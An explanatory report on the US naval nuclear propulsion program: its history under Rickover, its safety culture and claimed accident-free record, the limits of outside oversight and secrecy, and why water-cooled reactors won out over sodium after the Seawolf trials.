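# Admiral Rickover's naval reactors program: its safety culture and what it implies for a state-run AI project

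## What is the US naval nuclear propulsion program?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program designs, builds, operates, maintains and disposes of the nuclear reactors in the United States Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and a joint office called Naval Reactors runs it. Its first head, the Navy engineering officer Hyman G. Rickover, led it from 1948 to 1982. The program reported 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). In *Access anywhere, anytime*, its current director, Houston (2026), says its ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. The program also reports that it has never had a reactor accident, which is the main reason outsiders are interested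 in how it works.

The Navy wanted reactors because fission needs no oxygen. A diesel engine does, so a diesel submarine has to run on the surface, or close enough to it to draw air through a snorkel, and there an enemy can find it. It can hide by diving and switching to batteries, but these run down within several hours and it has to come up again. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water from the sea, and food is about the only thing that limits how long it can stay submerged. Reactors also let aircraft carriers cross oceans at high speed without tankers, and use the space their own fuel would have taken for aircraft fuel and weapons.

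### How a reactor drives a ship

A naval reactor heats water to make steam, much as a coal fire did in an old steamship, and the steam turns the propeller.

That source is fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of the right kind of uranium atom, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases heat and two or three neutrons. If on average one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate. Engineers then call the reactor critical, which is its normal operating state. The lighter nuclei, called fission products, are intensely radioactive, and much of reactor safety means keeping them cool and contained. The first barrier is the fuel element itself, whose corrosion-resistant cladding seals them in.

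The fuel elements together make up the core, which sits inside a heavy-walled pressure vessel. A shield around the vessel reduces the gamma rays and neutrons. Most of the reactor piping is in a compartment with a second shield, and nobody may enter that compartment until the reactor has shut down (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*).

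Operators govern the reaction with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as hafnium, a metal that the program helped to bring into reactor use. The further the rods are pulled out of the core, the more neutrons are free to split uranium. In an emergency, the operators or an automatic system can drive all the rods in at once. This is called a scram, and it stops the chain reaction within seconds. The core still needs cooling afterwards, because the fission products go on decaying and giving off heat. A scram is more serious at sea than on land, because a submarine's crew depends on the reactor for air, water and warmth as well as propulsion.

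From the core to the propeller, the heat travels like this:

1. Pumps push water through the core, where it picks up heat. This primary water stays under enough pressure that it does not boil, hence the name pressurized water reactor.
2. The hot water flows through steam generators. There it passes its heat across a watertight boundary to a separate loop of water, then returns to the core.
3. The water in the secondary loop is at lower pressure, so it boils. The steam drives the main turbines, which turn the propellers, and also the turbine generators, which supply the ship's electricity.
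4. The steam condenses back into water, and feed pumps return it to the steam generators.

The primary water always contains a little radioactivity, but it stays out of the turbines because the two loops never mix. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) attributes most of the radioactivity in liquid waste to specks of metal that corrode or wear off the inside of the plant and become radioactive near the core. Cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, is monitored most closely.

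The primary water carries heat and also slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. If the reactor starts to run hot, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the power drops without anyone touching a control. This is presumably a large part of what the program means when it calls its reactors inherently stable and says they can handle changes in power without immediate action by the operator.

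Naval reactors have to meet much tougher requirements than reactors in power stations. Their components must survive the shock of battle, make very little noise, sit close to the crew, handle frequent and rapid changes of power, and last a long time. The first core of USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, lasted about 62,000 miles before the Navy refueled the submarine in 1957. Current cores last more than a million miles, and the reactor in a Virginia-class attack submarine should run on its original fuel for the ship's entire planned 33-year life.

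### From Oak Ridge to Nautilus

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to succeed the wartime Manhattan Project, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy therefore could not build a reactor on its own. That year Rickover, then a captain in the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's ship-design office, went with several officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn the fundamentals of reactors. He was 46, had a master's degree in electrical engineering, and had headed the bureau's electrical section for much of the war.

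The Oak Ridge group found that the theory of nuclear power was in decent shape, but nobody had the technology for a shipboard plant. Someone had to develop new materials, design the components, work out how to fabricate them, and fit a steam plant into the hull of a submarine that would go deep under water. These were problems of engineering more than of science, and the organization Rickover later built fits that view, since it relied on industrial contractors and full-size test plants and worked to a delivery date.

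Back in Washington, Rickover argued for a naval program at every opportunity. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch, Code 390, inside the Bureau of Ships, with Rickover as its head. Early in 1949 he took a second post, in the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Reactor Development. Officials call this arrangement dual-hatted, because he held posts at once in the Navy, which controlled ships, and in the civilian agency that controlled atomic energy. His office therefore handled both the reactor and the ship, and he could settle disagreements between the two sides of the work.

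The program kept its dual structure after the Commission was abolished. The government moved the civilian half to what became the Department of Energy in the 1970s, and then in 2000 to a new agency within that department, the National Nuclear Security Administration. The director is still both an admiral and a deputy administrator of the civilian agency.

Rickover backed two reactor designs at first. Westinghouse worked on a pressurized water reactor at the Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh, and in 1950 General Electric began work on a reactor cooled by liquid sodium at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York. The Navy tried both at sea and chose the pressurized water reactor.

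Much of the work on the water-cooled plant ran in parallel. In August 1949 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, set January 1955 as the date for a submarine plant to be ready for sea. The Electric Boat company of Groton, Connecticut, began building Nautilus in August 1951, and her first crew reported for nuclear training in July 1952. No reactor of the kind had run by then. The prototype, a complete plant known as S1W, was still under construction in Idaho, inside a submarine hull surrounded by a 300,000-gallon tank of water to simulate the ocean. It first went critical on March 30, 1953. That June it ran at full power for 96 hours, long enough for a submerged crossing of the Atlantic.

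The submarine Nautilus put to sea under nuclear power on January 17, 1955, in the month the Navy had chosen more than five years earlier. In February it traveled 1,300 miles underwater from New London, Connecticut, to San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 84 hours. This was ten times as far as any submarine had previously gone submerged.

By then President Eisenhower had also made the program responsible for developing a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station began operating in 1957, and its design became the prototype for most commercial nuclear plants. Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years, until January 31, 1982, when he was 82. Seven admirals have led it since.

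### The program today

At the end of 2025 the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships, which are old submarines kept at the pier so that students can train on their reactors. There are more reactors than ships because each Nimitz-class carrier has two. The counts vary slightly with the date and what is included. The 2025 overview lists 66 combat submarines and 11 carriers in active service, and the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request to Congress, assumes the same numbers and a total of 96 reactor plants. The twelfth carrier is probably the *John F. Kennedy*, which was still in trials early in 2026.

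The Naval Nuclear Laboratory has four sites, which the government owns and a company, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates. Bettis and Knolls do the research and engineering and have nearly 8,000 staff between them. The Kesselring Site in New York has a working prototype reactor for tests and training. At the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho, engineers examine used cores and compare how the fuel performed at sea with the designers' predictions. *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, presented to senators in April 2026, describes this comparison.

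The program's prime contractors run its laboratories or buy its main equipment under direct contract with Naval Reactors. Fluor is one of them. Another, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the major reactor-plant components from private manufacturers. The heavy components take four to eight years to machine, weld, heat-treat and test.

Two private shipyards, Electric Boat in Groton and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, build all the nuclear ships. These two yards and four Navy-owned yards, in Virginia, Maine, Washington State and Hawaii, overhaul, refuel and retire the ships. The six yards employ about 70,000 people. New operators attend schools in Charleston, South Carolina, and then learn to run a live reactor on a moored training ship or at Kesselring before they join a ship. The program says it has trained over 158,000 people since it began.

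A small headquarters in Washington oversees the program and makes all the major technical decisions. Its engineers set the standards, and it stations representatives at the laboratories, prototypes, shipyards and prime contractors to watch the work. The Department of Energy's request for fiscal 2027 provides for 246 full-time federal employees at headquarters and the field office for the laboratories. That figure excludes people on the Navy's payroll, so it understates the central staff, but the staff is still far smaller than the shipyard workforce of 70,000. The department requested about $72 million for the 246 employees and their expenses, some 3 percent of its $2.39 billion request for the program. The Navy pays for the ships and part of the propulsion work out of its own budget.

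The present director, Admiral William Houston, took over in January 2024. Federal law makes his office responsible for naval reactors from research and design through disposal, which people in the program call "cradle to grave." This can take decades. Construction of S1W, the Idaho prototype, began in 1950, and the reactor shut down permanently in 1989. The Department of Energy's cleanup office finished removing it and handed back the site in 2026.

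### Safety culture and the four features

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organization treat hazards when no rule or inspector forces them to act. Suppose a sailor on night watch sees a gauge reading that is within limits but slightly odd. No procedure requires him to do anything, and nobody would find out if he ignored it. Whether he calls his supervisor, and whether the supervisor thanks him or is annoyed, depends on the safety culture. Houston describes the program's version as "a culture that treats technical rigor as a moral obligation."

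Accounts of the program usually attribute its record to four features: personal accountability, training, conservative design and intrusive oversight. Houston's article includes all four in some form. The program's own list is similar, though it puts strong central technical leadership first. Both lists come from people inside the program explaining their own success.

Rickover believed that accountability belongs to a person, never to a committee or an office. He said of responsibility, "You may delegate it, but it is still with you," and his test was whether one could point to the person responsible when something went wrong. Operators study physics, chemistry and thermodynamics before they touch a reactor, because they must know why a plant behaves as it does as well as what to do in a given situation.

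Conservative design means reactors that are simple in concept, with generous margins and thorough testing. It does not rule out all risk. The program's current statement of values, which Mueller and colleagues reproduce in their radiation-exposure report, calls for being "failure intolerant where necessary" while accepting calculated risks where practical. Houston describes the program's oversight as "continuous," but "intrusive" is perhaps more accurate, because headquarters keeps its own people inside other organizations' workplaces to look over the details.

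Not all of this is culture in the sense just given. A forgiving reactor design protects a careless crew as well as a careful one, and inspection is the kind of outside pressure that a safety culture is supposed to be able to do without. Accountability and training are closer to culture, because they affect what the sailor does about the odd gauge reading. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to borrow from the program, because a design rule or an inspection regime is much easier to copy than a habit. But Rickover put all four in place together, so nobody can separate their effects using the accident record alone.

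## How good is the safety record, and can outsiders check it?

In its 2025 overview, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program claims more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles without a reactor accident. It also claims never to have released radioactivity with an "adverse effect on human health or the quality of the environment." It says its standards and record surpass those of every other national or international nuclear program.

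The program does release some radioactivity, so its claim about releases is only that they have done no harm. It says all its activities together release about as much long-lived gamma radioactivity in a year as one typical commercial reactor. Its claim about accidents has no qualifier, so it depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the program's land-based reactors and defined a significant accident as one that degraded the fuel (GAO 1991). The program's own staff rank problems in a triangle, which NASA (2003) reproduced in a comparison of its safety practices with the Navy's. Minor deficiencies are at the base, followed by near misses and then incidents serious enough for a report to the director. A reactor accident is alone at the tip, and the NASA equivalent would be the loss of a Space Shuttle.

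A lot can go wrong at a reactor without causing an accident. In 1980 two former instructors at the Navy's training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, made 17 allegations, which GAO (1980) analyzed. The instructors said, among other things, that valves leaked radioactive water and steam, and that frequent malfunctions shut the plant down without warning. Even if both claims were true, neither problem would amount to a reactor accident. A crew could also falsify its reactor logs for months without causing one.

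The program's record also excludes ships lost or damaged for reasons other than a reactor accident, such as USS Thresher, which sank in 1963. In 2021 the submarine USS Connecticut hit an underwater mountain, and two crew members suffered moderate injuries. The Navy said the submarine's reactor and propulsion system were undamaged, CBS News reported, so the collision did not change the reactor record.

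The claim is still fair, because people near a reactor have most reason to fear a damaged core. But it is much narrower than saying that nothing has gone wrong.

### What a record of zero can prove

A record of zero accidents does not mean zero risk. If accidents happen at random, at a steady rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of N reactor-years without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/N as the 95 percent upper limit on the rate, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be below 5 percent. For 7,600 reactor-years the limit is 3/7,600, or about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years.

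That is less reassuring than it sounds. A fleet of 97 reactors runs up 2,910 reactor-years in 30 years, so even a low rate leaves room for an accident:

| True accident rate, per reactor-year | Chance of no accident in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of at least one in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 95% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 5% | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | 3% |

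The record all but rules out an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, but it does very little to separate 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. The Navy would have a 25 percent chance of an accident over the next three decades at the higher of those two rates, compared with 3 percent at the lower. More accident-free years will narrow the range only slowly. At 97 reactor-years a year, the program needs another 78 years to double its record, and about another 230 to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 1 in 10,000.

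The calculation assumes the accident rate has stayed the same since the 1950s, which is surely wrong. By 2003 the program had developed 27 plant designs, installed them in 210 ships and operated 500 reactor cores, according to NASA. If modern plants are safer than early ones, the upper limit is too high for today's fleet. But a new design has hardly any record, and even after 200 reactor-years without an accident, its upper limit would be 1 in 67. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, although ships of one class share a design and could share a defect. Finally, it assumes that the public would have heard about any accident.

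People often contrast the Navy's record with that of the commercial nuclear industry, but one commercial core melt against none in the Navy is almost no statistical evidence of a difference in safety. The commercial accident was the partial core melt at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Suppose that naval and commercial reactors had the same accident rate per reactor-year, and that one accident happened among them. The chance that it happened at a commercial plant would equal the commercial share of all reactor-years. That chance would fall below 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if commercial plants had fewer than 400 reactor-years against the Navy's 7,600.

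American companies passed that figure long ago. They have operated reactors for more than six decades, and a hundred plants accumulate 400 reactor-years in four years. If commercial and naval reactors were equally safe, the chance that a single core melt would be commercial is one in three if the industry had half the Navy's experience, and one in two if their experience were equal. With equal experience, it would take five commercial core melts and no naval ones to make luck an unlikely explanation.

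A naval reactor-year also differs from a commercial one. In 1991 the program's seven working land-based prototypes had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor, and GAO noted that they seldom ran at full power during training. A small core at low power has less heat to remove if something fails. But warship reactors face frequent changes in power and the possibility of combat. So even if someone did show that the Navy's accident rate was lower, better management would not necessarily be the reason.

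Small incidents would be a better guide to the program's safety, because there are enough of them to count. The nine prototype reactors that the program had operated by July 1990 produced more than 12,000 incident reports in 247 reactor-years, or nearly one per reactor per week. Most were trivial, but sorting such reports by severity and tracking them over time could show whether the margin of safety was growing or shrinking, which the absence of meltdowns cannot show. The program also has such reports for its ships, but outsiders generally cannot see them.

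### Who has authority over the program

Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, nor the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defense nuclear sites, has authority over Naval Reactors. The exemption goes back to an executive order of February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover's tenure ended. Congress wrote the order into law in 1984. The exemption lets Naval Reactors set and enforce its own standards for the safety of workers, operators and the public.

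The arrangement extends to ordinary workplace hazards. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026) write in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* that the program is "solely responsible" for occupational safety at its laboratories. It kept this authority after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. They say its rules are at least as strict as those for commercial sites. They report 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 for American industry in general in 2024, and no work-related deaths at the program's Energy Department sites in 40 years.

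They also report that near misses have been falling for almost 20 years, which they credit to the program's vigilance. They may be right, but the recorded number would also fall if people stopped reporting near misses, and an outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell which has happened. The figures also exclude the shipyards.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states do have authority over pollution at the laboratories. Between January 1988 and June 1990, New York's environmental department inspected the Knolls and Kesselring sites 24 times and found nothing reportable. In July 1990, Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation at Bettis over groundwater that old waste disposal had polluted. These inspectors check air, water and landfills, but they have no authority over reactor design or operation.

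An obvious objection is that the office responsible for getting nuclear ships to sea also decides whether they are safe. Defenders reply that the program works because responsibility is undivided. An engineer who expects an outside inspector to catch mistakes may look less hard for them, and a crew that lives a few yards from its reactor is well aware of the danger. This argument has some merit, but the program also invites outside reviews, and managers at its laboratories insist that these do not reduce their own responsibility. If they are right, it is hard to see why mandatory reviews would do any more damage. Secrecy is probably a stronger argument for exempting the program from them.

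### What the Navy keeps secret

Federal restrictions cover almost all information about naval propulsion plants, including their design, testing, operation, maintenance and repair, and related administration and training. Much of this information is unclassified, but the program still may not release it to the public. Officials told GAO that the restrictions are meant to protect the Navy's technical lead, stop other countries from acquiring the technology, and keep foreign ports open to American ships. Access to those ports depends on assurances that the ships follow the same safe practices abroad as at home.

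GAO's auditors read thousands of classified documents to see whether the program was using secrecy to hide embarrassing problems. They checked every document they came across in their work rather than a random sample. They questioned the classification of 11, and the program's own classifiers agreed that six needed none and two more needed only a lower level. One of the 11 described a crane that high winds had pushed ten feet along its track, and another described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. Reports of chemical spills and radioactive contamination, however, were in unclassified files. GAO concluded that the program classified too much out of caution, and that the secrecy had contributed to public mistrust.

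The auditors found no cover-up. But because of the secrecy, outsiders have to trust much of what the program and the Navy as a whole tell them.

In October 2026 the Navy fired the captain, the second in command and the top enlisted sailor of the nuclear attack submarine USS South Dakota without announcing it. *Entire command team of USS South Dakota relieved following grounding incident* (Slayton, 2026) recounts that *The Day*, a Connecticut newspaper, broke the story. The newspaper dated the firings to October 14 and reported that the submarine had met an "immediate navigational hazard" in September. That incident had first become public through a sailor's medal citation.

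Joe Courtney and Adam Smith, two senior Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, then complained to the Navy that the committee had heard nothing for nearly a month. The Navy had meanwhile confirmed the firings to a journalist (Ceder, *USS South Dakota command triad fired, draws ire of congressmen*, 2026). According to an Associated Press story, the lawmakers wrote in their letter that the submarine had run into something on the seabed (WGAU, *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback*, 2026). The Navy would not comment publicly. Five years earlier, it had announced the firing of the Connecticut's three leaders on the day it happened (U.S. Navy, *USS Connecticut (SSN 22) Command Leadership Relief*, 2021).

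None of these accounts mentions a problem with the South Dakota's reactor. The dispute is about the Navy's openness, and it matters here only because the public would depend on the Navy to report a reactor accident at sea.

### The 1991 review

GAO's review is the closest thing to an independent audit of the reactor record. It began in August 1989, when Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked GAO to investigate allegations about the laboratories and prototypes. These included claims that workers had received too much radiation, that a reactor design was unsafe, and that asbestos and waste were handled carelessly. Synar was also concerned that the program had historically received little outside oversight.

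The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to the program's information. They wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, asking anyone who knew of a problem to contact GAO's Albany office outside working hours. Their nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs in detail. When a Knolls employee told them one area was contaminated, they surveyed it themselves, though with instruments Knolls supplied. They found some contamination, far below the level that would require the laboratory to post a warning.

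To review the reactors' operating history, GAO staff read over 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports, selected by importance. They took every report on certain safety systems, every report of a possible environmental risk, every report since the start of 1988, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had graded as slightly more significant than the rest. In one typical report, a student pulled the wrong fuses and briefly cut the power, which made the reactor scram. In another, a worker entered the reactor space with one radiation meter when the rules required two. GAO concluded that no accident had ever degraded the fuel.

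For finding a serious accident, this selection was better than a random sample. A damaged core would almost certainly have involved a safety system, so the auditors would have had the report on it. But all 12,000 reports came from the nine land-based prototypes, whose 247 reactor-years are about 3 percent of the experience the program now claims. Taken alone, a clean record of that length puts the upper limit on the accident rate at about one in 80 reactor-years. GAO did not examine reactors on ships at sea, where the program has gained most of its experience, so its review falls far short of confirming the whole record.

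The auditors did find faults. In 1986, workers at the Kesselring site spent three months on an asbestos removal job where airborne asbestos levels exceeded federal limits, and the program's own investigators blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled such work. At Bettis, the auditors reviewed 16 incidents in which workers might have taken in radioactive material. None had, but in five of them the program decided that the workers' external doses might have been higher than first reported and raised the figures. At Knolls, plutonium research in the early 1950s, before Naval Reactors was involved with the site, had left two buildings contaminated.

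GAO's review was favorable overall and made no recommendations. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), GAO's testimony to Congress that April, found that the program's laboratories fully complied with federal and state standards on radioactive releases. The review is now 35 years old, and the program now operates only one land-based prototype.

### Reviews by invitation

Naval Reactors also asks the civilian NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review its classified safety analyses for each new plant design. Neither body can order a change or refuse a license, so the program decides what to do with their comments.

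These reviews have had some effect. The NRC once objected that a prototype did not meet its criteria for radiation releases in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications to fix this. In another case, a prototype in Idaho failed the standard test for where a reactor may be built. The dose at the site boundary would have been over the limit in a hypothetical accident that released 15 percent of the fission products. The NRC accepted the plant anyway, because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough.

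That reasoning would not help much with a submarine at a pier in a busy harbor. For ships in port, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says that the emergency plans a community already has for chemical spills or earthquakes would be enough to protect the public. It bases this claim on the unique design and operating conditions of its ships. The public cannot examine either, and has to rely on the judgment of the few outsiders with clearance. One such outsider, the NRC's deputy director for reactor regulation, told GAO that the program kept up an active dialogue about safety and had a history of monitoring itself aggressively.

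Other praise from outside is weaker evidence than it looks. In September 2003, the chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote to the program's director that it was a "model program" whose practices deserved imitation (Conway 2003). He was responding to the program's own annual reports, which the director had sent him, and to the joint studies by NASA and the Navy. The NASA study was an attempt to learn from the program, and the head of reactor safety at Naval Reactors helped to develop and verify its factual sections. The study relied on GAO's 1991 review for an outside judgment on incidents. The three endorsements are therefore not independent checks, and much of their value as evidence depends on GAO's review of the prototypes.

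### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can test a harbor for radioactivity even if the Navy withholds documents. The program has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s. Its staff test air, water, sediment and marine life around the shipyards and home ports, and the EPA and state and local governments have done their own surveys. The program says these surveys found no discernible effect on the environment.

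Outsiders have also checked sites that the program has given up. The EPA and the states concerned agreed that three former nuclear shipyards, in Mississippi, South Carolina and California, were clean enough for unrestricted use. The EPA and Connecticut's environmental department oversaw the cleanup of the Windsor training reactor site, which the program released in 2006. The reactor, the subject of the 1980 allegations, had operated for 34 years.

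The evidence about people who work near the reactors is similar. The program says nobody has received a radiation dose above 5 rem, the current federal annual limit, in any year since 1968. GAO found nothing to contradict this in records going back to 1967. Researchers at Yale, and later at New York University, followed more than 85,000 submariners. A Johns Hopkins study that began with 70,000 shipyard workers had grown to more than 370,000 by 2022. The program says none of these studies found a cancer risk linked to radiation exposure.

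This evidence supports the claim about harmful releases better than the claim about accidents. If a core had failed near a port and released fission products, outsiders could have detected them without the Navy's help. They would have found nothing if a core had failed in mid-ocean and the damage had stayed inside the reactor compartment. But to hide such a failure, the Navy would have needed the crew, the shipyard that removed the core and the engineers in Idaho who examined the fuel to keep quiet for decades. The difficulty of keeping that secret is probably a better reason to believe the claim about accidents than any outside review so far.

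## Why did the program choose water-cooled reactors over sodium?

The Navy's good accident record is probably due in part to its type of reactor. Every American nuclear ship now uses pressurized water, but work on liquid metal began earlier. In 1946, the Manhattan Project hired General Electric to study a metal-cooled reactor for a destroyer, according to Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*. An early design for a nuclear submarine also used liquid metal, an alloy of sodium and potassium, and put the reactor outside the hull along the keel. The Navy shelved that design, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970).

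Sodium appealed to engineers who thought uranium was scarce. A water-cooled reactor uses less than 1 percent of the energy in natural uranium. A breeder reactor turns some of the rest into plutonium fuel, but it needs a coolant, such as sodium, that does not slow neutrons much. General Electric was working on breeders for power stations, so engineers at its Knolls laboratory already knew something about sodium. Loewen (2012), in *The USS Seawolf Sodium-Cooled Reactor Submarine*, says Rickover also leaned toward sodium at first, though Loewen is an advocate who was helping to develop a sodium reactor when he wrote the paper.

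Rickover backed a water-cooled reactor at Westinghouse and a sodium-cooled one at General Electric. A gas-cooled design had dropped out by the summer of 1950. Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, compares backing both to the Manhattan Project, which pursued rival routes to the bomb so that one dead end would not stop the work. This was expensive, since Rickover ordered a prototype, a ship's reactor and a spare of each type, according to Loewen. By August 1950 the water plant was clearly going to be ready first, so it went into Nautilus, according to *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor*, a short history from the private Naval Reactors Historical Association (NR-HA). The second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, got the sodium reactor.

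Water was the cautious choice of coolant, but it meant taking a large risk on zirconium, a metal hardly anyone made. *Nuclear Navy*, the official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), describes Rickover's surprise at how little anyone knew about what hot water does to metals. The fuel also needed a cladding that would resist hot water and let neutrons through, and in 1947 Rickover settled on zirconium. American output the next year was about 86 pounds, at $135 to $235 a pound. By 1955, Bovey reports, the Atomic Energy Commission had contracts for 2.2 million pounds a year at $8 a pound or less.

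### Water and sodium compared

| | Pressurized water | Liquid sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point at atmospheric pressure | 212 °F | About 1,620 °F |
| Pressure in the plant | Very high | Low |
| Steam | Cooler, so the turbines are less efficient | Hotter, so the turbines are more efficient |
| Leak into the steam system | Contaminates the steam | Reacts violently with the water |
| Coolant's own radioactivity after shutdown | Mostly gone in minutes | Halves every 15 hours or so |
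| Freezing point | 32 °F | About 200 °F |
| Access for repairs | Fairly soon after shutdown | After many hours, and with air kept out |

Sodium has the advantage of low pressure. Water at 600 °F stays liquid only above about 1,500 pounds per square inch, roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure, so a water plant needs a thick steel vessel and heavy pipes. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes to steam and the core can lose its cooling. Sodium at that temperature is far below its boiling point, so it can run hotter at low pressure. This makes hotter steam, from which a turbine gets more work per unit of heat. Because sodium is a metal, it can also be moved by an electromagnetic pump, which has no moving parts and no seals to leak.

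General Electric's design lost some of the efficiency because its reactor used neutrons of intermediate speed. These are less likely to split uranium than slow neutrons, so the reactor needed more uranium for the same power.

The worst problem with sodium was in the steam generator, where only a metal wall separates the coolant from the boiling water. If the wall leaks, the sodium reacts with the water, producing heat, hydrogen that can explode, and caustic soda that corrodes steel. The same leak in a water-cooled plant is much less serious. Sodium also burns in air, which complicates any repair that involves opening a pipe.

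Repairs had to wait in any case, because neutrons in the core turn some of the sodium into sodium-24, which gives off very penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of about 15 hours. About a third of it is left after one day, 4 percent after three days and one part in 2,300 after a week. In a water-cooled reactor, the main radioactive product in the water itself is nitrogen-16, which has a half-life of about seven seconds, so its radiation falls more than 100,000-fold in two minutes. Specks of radioactive metal in the water last far longer, but they give off much less radiation than a loop full of fresh sodium-24. On a submarine, this difference could determine whether the crew fixed a stuck valve at sea or had to head home without fixing it.

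Sodium could freeze in the pipes whenever the core was not making enough heat, so something else had to keep them warm, and a ship with its reactor off has little power to spare. Some Soviet submarines later used lead-bismuth coolant, which froze solid in their reactors when their bases stopped heating it.

### Seawolf

General Electric built its land prototype, S1G, inside a steel sphere 225 feet across at West Milton, New York. The steam generators had double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls. Mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, would mean that one of the walls had failed.

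S1G was ready to operate in the spring of 1955, two years after the water prototype. In June it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles. In July the operators found traces of mercury in the sodium. By the end of the summer every superheater, which heats steam beyond its boiling point to get more work from it, had also sprung a leak. The operators could bypass the superheaters and accept less power, but not the steam generator. They did not have both steam loops running again until January 1956.

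Electric Boat had launched Seawolf that same July, and workers were already installing her machinery. The prototype revealed faults before the ship went to sea, but the schedule left no time to replace her equipment before her first trials. The engineers did change the fluid between the tube walls from mercury to a sodium-potassium alloy.

Seawolf's plant ran well at low power in June and July 1956. On August 19, during a full-power run at the dock, the alloy leaked and aggravated stress corrosion, in which chemical attack cracks metal already under tension. This caused two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater. The engineers bypassed the superheaters again. For a few weeks it looked as if the submarine might need long repairs before she could sail.

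Early in November Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one like Nautilus's. Hewlett and Duncan say the leaks mattered less to him than the general limits of sodium plants. He called them "expensive to build, complex to operate," slow to repair, and liable to long shutdowns after even minor malfunctions. These complaints are about running a warship rather than about core accidents, though a plant that keeps breaking down gives its crew more chances to make a serious mistake.

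The Navy used Seawolf in the meantime. The submarine completed its first sea trials on reduced power in February 1957 and entered service in March. Loewen puts its usable power at 80 percent of the design figure. It stayed submerged from August 7 to October 6, 1958, traveling more than 13,700 nautical miles at an average of nine or ten knots. It returned to Electric Boat that December for the conversion and was out of commission until September 30, 1960, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf II*. The Navy dropped the old reactor into 9,100 feet of water off Delaware in 1959.

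By then Seawolf had covered 71,611 miles on sodium, more than Nautilus covered on her first core. A sodium submarine could clearly work, but it is harder to say whether it could have worked well, because the trial was not a clean comparison of coolants. Loewen blames the leaks on the superheaters' stainless steel, and says the planners missed Navy laboratory reports on what sodium does to it. A different steel might have prevented them. Hewlett and Duncan also blame part of the delay on Knolls, which General Electric had set up for general research and which was slow to become an engineering shop. Nobody had to solve the steam generator problem because Nautilus worked, but they think Rickover's group would have had to if she had failed.

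Even if the leaks were partly bad luck, Rickover's case against sodium still holds, because better steel would not have shortened the half-life of sodium-24 or stopped sodium from freezing.

### How a water reactor steadies itself

Water has another advantage. The feedback that cuts the power when the reactor runs hot also raises it when the ship needs more steam. Suppose the captain orders more speed:

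1. The throttle opens and the turbines draw more steam.
2. The steam generators take more heat out of the primary water, which returns to the core cooler than before.
3. The cooler, denser water slows neutrons better, so the power climbs.
4. The extra power warms the water. When the average temperature in the core is back where it started, the power stops climbing and holds at the new level.

Nobody has moved a control rod. If the turbines draw less steam, the same steps run in reverse.

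Engineers measure the imbalance in a chain reaction as reactivity. It is zero when the power is steady, positive when the power is growing and negative when it is falling. The effect of the water's temperature is:

*change in reactivity = temperature coefficient × change in temperature*

The coefficient has to be negative for the reactor to steady itself. The Navy keeps its values secret, but civilian pressurized water reactors commonly have coefficients of a few ten-thousandths per degree Celsius, which vary as the fuel ages. If we assume a round figure of −0.0002 and that the extra steam cools the water in the core by 5 °C on average, reactivity changes by (−0.0002) × (−5) = +0.001, so each generation of neutrons is about 0.1 percent larger than the one before.

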